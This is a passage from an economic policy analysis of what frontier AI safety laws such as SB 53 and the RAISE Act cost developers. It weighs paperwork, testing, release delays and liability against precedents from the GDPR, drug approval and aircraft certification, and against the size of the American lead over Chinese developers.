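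O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally take opposite sides on how much to regulate AI, expect this cost to fall further as AI takes over compliance work such as drafting required reports, following changes in the law and corresponding with regulators. They propose that some rules take effect only once AI can do this work for less than a set amount. This might help with rules that apply to thousands of small businesses, but it would save a frontier developer too little on paperwork to justify postponing a safety law.

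### Testing and outside audits

Tests cost more than reports because they use computing power and scarce specialists. CAISI's yearly budget of $15 million gives a rough sense of scale. Ten times that, $150 million, would be less than one day of Anthropic's revenue but more than the $100 million that a training run at the threshold cost in 2023. Thorough testing could therefore be a serious expense for a smaller company just above the threshold.

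Anthropic's staff moves show the cost of a much larger effort. The company moved dozens of people to safety and security work and then began moving more than 100, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. At $400,000 a year each, the figure Karpf gave for entry-level jobs at Anthropic, 100 people cost $40 million a year, or less than six hours of the company's revenue. The true figure is higher because several of those moving are senior leaders.

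The larger cost is probably the opportunity cost of the work these people no longer do on new models. But the company also benefits. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had a commercial reason to do some of this work anyway, because a thief who copied its models would harm the company as well as the public.

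No law required these staff moves, and SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic published its plan for meeting SB 53 on 19 December 2025, before the law took effect. The plan described how the company tests for cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control. SB 53 adds little expense for developers that already run such tests, but others have to set them up from scratch.

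O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to make testing cheaper too. Some developers already use models to search other models for weaknesses. However, a company would then need to check that the testing model was reliable. Safety rules might also require work that AI cannot do from a computer, such as guarding a data centre.

### Days of delay before release

SB 53 lets companies decide when to release their models, so it delays a release only if the required report, or the assessment it describes, is unfinished when the model is otherwise ready.

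Even a short delay can cost far more than the paperwork. Anthropic's revenue run rate, its recent sales scaled up to a full year, reached $81 billion in the autumn, according to a filing covered in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). If a new model would raise sales by 10%, a two-week delay would cost the company 10% of two weeks' revenue, or about $310 million, since it would keep selling its existing models. That is more than 400 times the highest estimate for the RAISE Act's paperwork. If the new model would raise sales by only 1%, the loss would still be $31 million.

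The objectors were therefore right to stress delay where a rule makes developers wait, and hours of paperwork are a poor measure of such a rule's burden.

### Expected liability

Fines under SB 53 would hardly matter to a large developer. Ten fines at the $1 million maximum would equal about 80 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly turnover, which is $2.4 billion for a company with a turnover of $81 billion. A company that complies should seldom have to pay either fine.

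Damages for a disaster could be much larger. If a developer's models had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, full liability would cost the developer $50 million a year on average. An insurer would probably charge more, because nobody knows the true odds.

Unlike the other costs, the expected harm of $50 million exists with or without the law. Liability moves this cost from the victims to the developer, whose decisions affect the risk. Lawyers' fees and excessive caution are new costs, but the compensation itself is not a loss to society. An estimate that includes damages as a burden on developers should also include them as a benefit to the people who receive them.

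### What the size thresholds do for small developers

A fixed cost can take a much larger share of revenue from a small developer than from a large one. Suppose the requirements cost every developer $10 million a year, far more than any of the paperwork estimates. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in sales and 10% for one with $100 million. If both had Anthropic's 11% operating margin, the large company's profit would fall from $1.1 billion to $1.09 billion and the small company's from $11 million to $1 million.

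The worry is sound, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely avoid the problem. Their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For these developers, $10 million is less than 2% of revenue, and the highest paperwork estimate, $700,000, is less than 0.14%. Under SB 53, a company with less revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations still has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, but it does not have to publish a safety plan or send quarterly summaries. A company below the computing threshold has none of these duties.

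O'Keefe and Frazier point out that a threshold based only on computing power protects small firms less over time, because computing gets cheaper. If its price halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost $25 million in 2027, and more companies could afford to exceed the threshold. The EU's lower threshold has no revenue test, so the fixed-cost argument is stronger there.

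The argument is strongest for rules that cover ordinary businesses. California's economists counted 52,326 companies subject to the state's privacy law, many much smaller than any frontier developer. At the state's blended wage of $56.40 an hour, 120 hours of work costs $6,768. Rinehart notes that a small business without compliance staff might have to hire consultants at $148 an hour, which would raise the bill to $17,760.

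Startups that build on large developers' models could also pay indirectly, through higher prices. But if Anthropic passed $700,000 in paperwork costs on to its customers, its prices would rise by less than a thousandth of one percent. The delay or withdrawal of a model is a much greater risk to a startup, and the size thresholds do not prevent it.

### Anthropic's delay and the rise in its shares

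On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which moved the initial training of Anthropic's next model from November to January. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident caused the decision. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, which suggests that delay doesn't always destroy profit.

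That rise was worth about $85 billion. Training a model six weeks later is unlikely to make a company worth that much more, so other news probably caused most of it. There was plenty that day:

- Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, gave these as the main reason for the rise.
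- 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a Chinese market report, mentioned rumours that November's recurring revenue had beaten expectations.
- The whole market was rising. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) put the Nasdaq index up 1.45% by the close.
- Anthropic also announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

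Large moves were also normal for the share. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November at $83, and Monday, 30 November was its seventh day of trading. The price had already fallen into the $70s during a sell-off of AI companies. On the Friday before the announcement it rose 10.98%, more than it did at Monday's opening, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). This trading history is too short to show how much the price would have moved on Monday without the delay.

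The delay may even have lowered the price. If the other news alone would have raised the shares by 10% at the opening, the delay cost investors 3%. Or investors may have expected a longer delay and been relieved. The episode shows that an AI company can announce a delay without its share price collapsing, but not whether the delay raised or lowered the company's value.

Anthropic's investors may also be unusual. The company told them in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against its mission of developing AI responsibly. Its founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders could not easily stop a delay. Investors who disliked this arrangement could choose not to invest. Executives at a company whose shareholders can remove them might have less freedom to delay.

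### Do customers and investors reward safety?

Other evidence on profits is mixed, and most of it is analysts' opinion. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst, Rolfes, who said a serious safety failure could lead to legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and a loss of trust among business customers. All of these would reduce profit, so spending on safety can pay for itself. But Rolfes did not estimate how much any of them would cost, and a failure by one developer could also bring tighter rules for careful developers.

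Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share sale on record, two months after Amodei publicly asked the industry to slow down. His request did not scare investors away, though they may have bought in spite of it. Mowshowitz thought the company played down in its filing how much it would give up for safety.

In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic commits in the filing to embedded evaluators but treats any further pacing as a task for the whole industry. Anthropic also describes using AI to build better AI as the core of its business and predicts that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Companies have a legal reason to describe their risks fully in such documents, so the warning may be exaggerated. But it fits the objectors' view that a developer that slows down alone will suffer.

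Customers seem to respond to model quality. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered poor by the company's own standards. He attributed the slowdown mainly to models that customers liked less and to strong competition from OpenAI. A late model could have a similar effect. But few companies grow by 45% in a bad quarter, so a developer in this position can absorb some delay and still expand quickly.

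A short delay might lose a developer few customers. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), businesses have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems they use to test and release software, and replacing it would be expensive. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, while the cost of switching lasts longer. At that rate, a six-week delay would reduce a lead by about 8% to 15%. Few businesses would replace a working tool over that, but a year's delay would reduce the lead by half or more.

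None of this shows that customers pay extra for protection against catastrophes. A business that wants reliable software and one that worries about engineered viruses may choose the same supplier, and sales figures don't show why each one chose it.

### Waiting alone and waiting together

A delay costs a developer more if its rivals keep going. Suppose a developer with $80 billion in annual sales waits six weeks to release a model that would add $8 billion a year in new demand. If all its rivals wait too, it loses six weeks of that new demand. If it waits alone, it may also lose some existing customers to a rival's newer model, and in this example they stay away for two years because switching back is expensive.

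| Who waits six weeks | Share of existing customers who leave | Sales the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer | None | $0.9 billion |
| Only this developer | 0.5% | $1.7 billion |
| Only this developer | 5% | $8.9 billion |

The figures are invented, but they show why estimates based on one company's delay can mislead. When customers leave for a rival, the rival gains the sales that the first company loses, so the industry as a whole loses only the demand that nobody serves during the wait. A developer that waits alone and loses 5% of its customers might report a cost of $8.9 billion, although a rule that bound every competitor would have cost it about a tenth as much. If the rule didn't bind foreign developers, the cost would rise back toward $8.9 billion.

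A delay also costs developers less if they know its length in advance and can plan other work for that time. Cirrone and Chu (2026), in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*, report that the money from Anthropic's share sale covers about one year of computing costs, and that the company cannot cancel its computing contracts. Six weeks of computing costs roughly $9 billion, which is what Anthropic would pay for idle chips if a delay of that length stopped all its work. The real figure is much smaller, because the company can use the chips to serve customers or run safety research.

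After an earlier temporary slowdown by Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Adler was concerned with safety, but the same change would also reduce the money a company loses with each delay.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Most of the missing data is in the developers' own records. To measure what a mandate costs, researchers would need:

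- the dates on which a developer finished training each model, finished testing it, completed the required documents and released it
- the hours, fees and computing power it spent on each legal duty, and how much of this it spent before the law existed
- its sales and cancellations around each delay, alongside those of rivals that did and did not wait
- fines, settlements and the premiums that insurers charge developers with stronger and weaker safeguards
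- changes in share prices after many safety announcements by several companies, compared with the rest of the market

The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so regulators could start collecting some of these figures before then and compare them with later ones. Even good records would leave some doubt, because there are only a few frontier developers to study and a single successful model can change a company's sales more than any rule. The release dates would probably be the most useful, because they would show whether safety work delayed a model's release or finished while the company was still preparing the launch.

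## What earlier regulation did to innovation in other industries

Both sides of the debate over AI mandates cite other industries. Opponents cite Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, in which he blamed regulatory burdens on young technology companies for part of Europe's innovation gap with the United States. Supporters cite medicines and aircraft, which companies may not sell until a regulator approves them. Economists have measured what some of these rules did to investment, new products and patents, but have less often measured the harm the rules prevented.

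### Venture investment after the EU's data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over the data companies hold about them, such as seeing or erasing it, and regulators can fine large companies up to 4% of their yearly revenue. It covers any firm that processes the personal data of people in the EU, so both Google and a two-person startup have to comply.

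In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman estimated how the law affected startup funding. They compared the monthly number of venture deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. Any gap that opened after the law took effect measures its impact, assuming the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. According to INFORMS (2021), which published the study, EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to American ones. The fall was 34% for early-stage deals and about 31% for companies that rely heavily on data.

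The comparison may exaggerate Europe's loss if investors moved their money to America. Suppose each region had 100 deals a month and ten moved from Europe to America. Europe's count would fall by 10%, to 90, but it would be 18% below the new American count of 110, and the world total would not change. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* quotes the three economists' warning that they could not tell whether this had happened. A comparison with countries outside the United States gave similar results, however, so a shift to America probably does not explain the whole fall. The study also covers less than a year under the law, and the effects were largest in the first six months.

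Later work narrowed the finding by showing that the effect is clearest for foreign investors, who know less about local law. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21%. Deals by European investors fell by about 13%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. A revised version (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also compared industries that depend more and less on data. In the more data-dependent European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European partner fell by 19.2%.

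Jia and colleagues think investors withdrew because they could not tell which products would remain legal or what it would cost to change them. When the law took effect, courts had not settled what counted as compliance, and many of the large platforms that startups depend on announced their own plans only around the deadline. This explanation supports the complaint that SB 1047 was vague more than the complaint about paperwork. None of these studies measured what the unfunded startups would have produced, or what Europeans gained in privacy.

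### Apps that left the market or never reached it

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47.2%.

The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of usage, so few people missed them. The researchers thought the larger loss came from apps that developers never launched. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, nearly as much as the number of all new apps, so the law seems to have stopped future successes almost as often as failures. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, a stricter law would mainly discourage the failures. Janßen and her co-authors estimated that users would eventually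 lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps if success is completely unpredictable, and 17.5% if developers can predict it slightly.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) disputed the cause. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would start removing outdated apps, and it was also getting better at detecting copies and other low-quality apps. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on a single day more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop in its total.

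The Oxford criticism is strong for the apps that disappeared, because Janßen and her colleagues had no region unaffected by the law to use as a comparison. When they compared developers by country, 42% of apps from the EU had left within a year, against 38% to 50% of apps from six distant countries, such as Japan and India. They attributed this to the law's worldwide reach, but a clean-up by Google would produce the same pattern. Their evidence on new apps is better, because launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, and one in eleven of the German developers they surveyed had chosen not to launch a finished app because of the law.

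Even if the GDPR caused the whole decline, having fewer products is not necessarily a net loss. A tenth torch app mostly takes users from the other nine, so society gains little from the money spent developing it. Janßen and colleagues calculated that the market already had too many apps before the law if users' true benefit was less than 28% of their estimate, and they said they lacked confidence in that estimate's dollar value. They also left privacy out of their main figures. A rough check put the privacy gain at $1 to $11 per user a year and the loss at about $29, but it counted only a small drop in the number of sensitive permissions that apps requested and left out people's other new rights over their data.

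### French companies that stay below 50 employees

In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to study 182,347 companies between 1994 and 2007. The share of companies holding a patent generally rises with company size, but it drops just below 50 employees.

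Companies near the threshold might differ from others in some way unrelated to the law, so the economists ran a second test. When foreign demand for a company's exports rose, it usually filed more patents, because a bigger market makes an invention more valuable. Patent filings increased much less at companies with 45 to 49 employees. These companies apparently passed up chances to grow because growth would bring them under the rules.

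Using a model of the economy, Aghion and his colleagues then estimated that the rules act like a tax of about 2.6% on profit and reduce innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Almost all of the lost innovation consists of small improvements. The rules had no clear effect on the most-cited 10% of patents, perhaps because a company that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants a large gain in return. The study did not count what employees gain from better protection, and it left out France's largest companies.

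This evidence is relevant to AI rules that apply only above a threshold. If a developer just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold had an 11% profit margin, the highest estimate of paperwork costs, $700,000, would be about 1.3% of its profit, or half the French burden. The owner of a company with 49 employees may be content to keep it that size, but a frontier developer usually needs far more than $500 million a year to pay for its next models. Few would therefore stay below the revenue threshold to avoid a safety plan. A threshold in computing power is easier to stay under. A developer could stop training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just short of the American threshold, and spend the savings on other ways to improve the model.

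### American drug approval after 1962

Licensing has a closer precedent in medicine. Before 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to reject a new drug as unsafe. Amendments that year required the manufacturer to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe, removed the deadline and put clinical trials under the FDA's control.

Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the average number of drugs with a new active ingredient reaching the American market fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To rule out other causes, Peltzman built a model from the size of the drug market and spending on doctors before 1962. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the later period, so he attributed the whole fall to the 1962 law. The United States also fell behind Britain, introducing 13% more new drugs than Britain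 in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71.

Peltzman recognized that if the FDA had blocked only useless drugs, this fall would have saved patients money and lost them nothing, so he checked whether the law had improved the drugs that remained. If advertising had misled doctors before 1962, they should have prescribed less of each new drug as they learned how well it worked, but demand barely fell. He concluded that patients were losing $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, far more than they saved on ineffective ones, and that on balance the law cost them as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines.

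Some of Peltzman's data can be read as more favorable to regulation. He classified drugs by the American Medical Association's evaluations, deliberately counting any drug with inconclusive evidence as ineffective. By that standard, 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were ineffective, but only 2 of 94 from 1964–70. He gave this result little weight because the numbers were small and patients had not wasted much money on such drugs. His main method also assumes that doctors discover a drug's true value through use. That is plausible for a painkiller, but much less so for a drug that slightly raises the risk of a heart attack ten years later.

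More importantly, his article leaves out safety, which he covered in a longer study. If each life is worth $1 million in 1970 dollars, preventing 300 to 400 deaths a year would have offset the loss. Thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, helped get the amendments passed, but it is poor evidence for them because the FDA had already kept it off the American market under the older law. That success supports safety review before sale, which a frontier licence would require, more than the proof of effectiveness that Congress added.

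A newer working paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, shows that the costs and benefits of looser rules vary. Faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought "unprecedented net benefits", so an unnecessary delay can do great harm when a product is urgently needed. Easier entry for generic drugs after 2017 discouraged the invention of new ones and would look like a failure if judged by innovation alone, but consumers gained more from lower prices than they lost.

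Drug approval also affected who innovated. Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* found that the rules were a major reason for rising costs and risks in drug development, and that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI fear that AI licensing would concentrate innovation in the same way.

### Aircraft certification

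Amodei modelled his licensing proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve the design of every new American airliner before it can carry passengers. According to the FAA, approval can take five to nine years for a new type of aircraft and typically takes three to five for a modified one. A careful manufacturer would spend much of that time on design work and test flights anyway, so the rule itself adds a shorter delay.

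Airline travel has become extremely safe. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on an American airliner killed more than one person. Governments certify airliners, but they also license pilots, control air traffic and investigate crashes, and engines have become more reliable. Every country with a large aircraft industry requires certification, so researchers have no uncertified industry for comparison and cannot say how many lives certification alone has saved.

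The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. The FAA delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees, and its officials did not fully understand a flight-control program that could push the plane's nose down if a single sensor failed. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the model for 20 months and Boeing lost billions of dollars, so a stricter review might have been cheaper even for Boeing. The case supports Karpf's doubts about evaluators who depend on the companies they assess.

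Aviation resembles frontier AI in that a few very large companies build the most complex products. But engineers can bend a wing until it breaks and compare the result with the forces it will meet in flight, and no equivalent test exists yet for catastrophic risks from AI. Airliners also stay in production for decades, while AI developers replace their best models within months, so a model would be obsolete by the end of a five-year review.

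### Rules that spur innovation

Regulation can also lead to inventions. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can push companies to find better methods they had overlooked. A factory that has to emit less solvent, for example, might learn to capture and reuse it, and so buy less. This idea, the Porter hypothesis, applies best to rules that set a goal and let companies decide how to reach it.

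Economists usually test the Porter hypothesis in two versions. The weak version is that rules increase some kinds of innovation, and the strong version is that companies gain more from this innovation than they spend on compliance. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American manufacturers spent more on research after their environmental compliance costs rose, but found little sign of extra patents. In 2013, Stefan Ambec and three colleagues reviewed two decades of such studies and found good support for the weak version and mixed results for the strong one.

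Research on labour law is similarly divided. As Aghion and colleagues recount, one group of economists found more innovation in American states that restricted unfair dismissal, and argued that employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer could not threaten to fire them. Another group studied the same laws and found that productivity and employment fell. In France, the 50-employee rules reduced most kinds of patenting, but not patenting of labour-saving inventions, which help a company produce more without hiring.

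An AI mandate would probably have the weak effect. A law that required tests for dangerous capabilities would create demand for better tests, and developers or outside auditors would try to supply them. The strong effect is more likely for duties that also protect the developer's own business, such as cybersecurity, than for tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Even if the public safety benefits exceeded the mandate's costs, developers could still earn lower profits.

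### What the precedents predict for AI

Each precedent resembles a different part of the AI proposals.

| Earlier rule | Whom it binds | Approval before sale? | Closest AI measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Companies of any size that handle Europeans' data | No | The broadly worded duties in the EU AI Act, though these bind far fewer companies |
| French labour rules | Companies with 50 or more employees | No | Size thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
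| Drug amendments of 1962 | Every maker of a new medicine | Yes | The licence in the MONITOR Act |
| Aircraft certification | A few large manufacturers and their suppliers | Yes | Amodei's licensing plan |

A disclosure law that covers only the largest developers will probably do little damage to AI startups. Venture deals and new apps fell after the GDPR, but that law applied directly to small companies. Startups could still suffer indirectly, as they did under the GDPR, if they have to wait for the large companies they depend on to decide how to comply. Clear guidance before a law takes effect should reduce this harm. Investors would probably be most nervous in the first months.

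Licensing is more likely to reduce the number of models or delay their release, and to favour companies that can afford a long review. The drug evidence is the best support for the industry's fear of delay. It also suggests a remedy, since Congress removed the FDA's deadline in the same law that required more proof. A licensing law for AI could give the regulator a fixed period to object, as the FDA had before 1962. But an understaffed regulator might then have to let through models it had not properly examined.

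Nobody can use the 26% fall in European deals or the 61% fall in new drugs to estimate the effect on frontier models, because the duties, companies and products are too different. Nor can researchers repeat the French study for AI, because there are too few frontier developers to compare. Innovation in AI may also respond differently because developers use each model to help build the next, so one delayed release could delay several later ones.

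The precedents are even less useful for estimating the benefits. Drug and aircraft regulators deal with harms that happen often enough for them to learn from past cases, while the frontier AI laws are meant to prevent disasters that may never happen. If a mandate prevented one catastrophe in fifty years, a study of any other year in that period would find costs but no benefit.

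## Whether foreign rivals would take the lead

Even a mandate that costs developers little could be a mistake if it let China overtake the United States. The chance of that happening depends on how far ahead American developers are, how much the rule would slow them and how freely Chinese developers can work. The case against the mandate also depends on how valuable it is for the United States to stay ahead.

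### How far ahead American developers are

Researchers usually measure the lead in time, by finding when an American company first released a model that scored as well as the best Chinese or open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

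That gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared, so the figure depends partly on the date of measurement. Over a longer period, there is no clear trend in Raschka's numbers. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026.

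Two other estimates are slightly higher. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between the best open-weight and closed models since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months, using the evaluation group METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

The US government's tests found a wider gap. CAISI (2026) judged in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, although DeepSeek's published results suggested about two. DeepSeek had chosen which tests to report, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included some private tests. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, they scored 96% and 99%.

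*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public tests. The private figures are probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions can end up in the training data by accident.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has measured hacking ability separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Later that month, AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3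 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model performed comparably to a model Anthropic had released in June, so the gap had stayed roughly the same.

| Source | Model or group | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
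| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Best open-weight models, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields, some tests private | 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |

These figures could overstate or understate the American lead. Some Chinese companies keep their strongest models private, so a comparison of open-weight models may exaggerate it. American developers also have unreleased models, which would make their true lead longer.

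The lead also varies between American companies. Franzen (2026) reported in October, in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, that the Chinese model had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index. Most of the evidence fits a lead of three to eight months for the best American models, which is consistent with Amodei's view that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

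### A one-off delay and a slower pace

A mandate's effect on this lead depends on whether it delays developers once or keeps slowing them down. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and both countries normally progress at the same speed. If a new law delays the Americans by one month while they set up their tests, their lead falls to five months and stays there once they return to their normal speed.

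Now suppose the law holds the Americans to 80% of their rival's speed. Each month they make 0.8 months of progress and the rival makes a full month's, so the lead shrinks by 0.2 months every month. In general, a lead of L months at a relative speed of r lasts

L / (1 − r) months

Here, a six-month lead divided by 0.2 gives 30 months. The three-month lead that Raschka measured would give 15 months, and CAISI's eight-month lead would give 40.

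A licence that only holds up releases would work more like a one-off delay. If a regulator took 60 days to approve each model while the developer worked on the next one, every release would come 60 days late, but the delays would not add up. A 93-day lead in released models would fall to 33 days and stay there, while the lead in unreleased models would not change. American companies could still lose customers, but the delay would not let Chinese researchers overtake them.

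Amodei's proposed waiting period is more likely to slow the pace, because a developer could not use a new model to build its successor until the wait was over. If each generation took six months and a two-month wait stopped all work, a generation would take eight months and a six-month lead would disappear in two years. Lifland's group expects a much smaller delay because researchers would keep working with the previous model. A strict limit on the growth of capabilities could use up the lead quickly, because researchers could not get around it by working with the previous model.

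### When the follower learns from the leader

The calculation so far assumes the two countries work independently, but Chinese developers also learn from American models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' outputs and train on them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this, but OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such copying might explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind at hacking.

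Suppose that half of the rival's progress comes from copying and that this half slows down in step with the Americans. If they move at 80% of their former speed, the rival moves at 90% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8). The lead now shrinks by only 0.1 months a month and lasts 60 months instead of 30. If s is the share of progress that comes from copying, the lead lasts

L / ((1 − r) × (1 − s)) months

| What happens to American developers | Six-month lead if the rival works independently | Six-month lead if half the rival's progress is copied |
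|---|---|---|
| They stop for one month | 5 months left | 5.5 months left |
| They stop for six months | Gone | 3 months left |
| They move at 80% speed | Gone after 30 months | Gone after 60 months |

Nobody knows how much of a foreign rival's progress comes from copying the leading developers. If those developers slowed down, a rival could keep learning for some time from models that are already public, so its own progress would not slow at once. Copying should also become less useful as the rival catches up, because there is less left to copy.

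Rivals learn by copying American models, so if American developers delay releases while continuing their research, their lead in research could even grow. But they would have the best public model for less of the time. If a rival needs four months to match each new model, and the Americans release one every six months, they have the best public model to themselves for two thirds of the time. If they release one every eight months, that falls to half.

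Mozilla's figures suggest that open-weight models may be doing more than following closed ones. The length of task that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. In September, closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But that is a long time to extrapolate either trend, and a developer that depended on copying would slow to the leader's pace as it caught up. If open-weight models passed closed ones, that would be good evidence that their developers no longer needed to copy.

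### Chips may matter more than safety rules

A shortage of advanced chips already slows Chinese developers. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It reports that executives at leading Chinese labs call the shortage a main obstacle. Chinese labs remain within months of the frontier anyway, so either computing power matters less than Anthropic thinks or the labs have found ways around the shortage.

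There is evidence that Chinese companies have gained access to restricted American chips despite export controls. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, trained their main models in Southeast Asian data centres that contained restricted chips. There was a gap in American export controls, which covered the sale of a chip but not its use from abroad.

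A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to such data centres.

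If that halved the speed of Chinese developers in general, the American lead would grow even under a strict mandate. Every ten months, developers moving at 80% of their old speed would gain three months on rivals moving at 50%. The Moonshot forecast comes from unnamed sources and describes the worst case, and the company may find other suppliers. But it suggests that chip policy could change the lead more than most safety laws would. Anthropic thinks tighter controls and a crackdown on copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would leave time for a lot of testing.

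Some people worry that chip controls push China to build its own supply faster. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on chips years before the controls and still cannot make enough. Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, so its argument deserves some caution. Still, anyone who opposes a safety law because a few weeks' delay would help China should also care about chip supply, which could make a difference of many months.

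Money may also limit how long Chinese developers can keep up, since a developer that gives its model away needs another way to fund the next one. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the gap will depend more on economics than on ability in the long run.

### American companies that use Chinese models

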